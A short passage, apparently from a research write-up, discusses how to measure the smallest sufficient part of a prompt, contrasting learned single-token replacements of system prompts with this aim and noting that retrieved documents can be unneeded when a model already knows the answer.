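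Some work on shortening prompts doesn't measure sufficient subsets. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trains one new embedding to replace a long system prompt, and the model keeps the role, style and constraints that the prompt describes. Training transfers the content of the prompt into an embedding that wasn't part of it, so the one-token length shows how far the prompt can be compressed rather than the number of its original words the model needs.

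Retrieved documents raise another difficulty, because a model may be able to answer the question without them. If it names Tokyo as the capital of Japan with no document in the prompt, the smallest sufficient part of an encyclopedia article on Japan is empty, no matter how much the model uses the article when it is included. Asking the question once without the document before starting the search would identify these cases.
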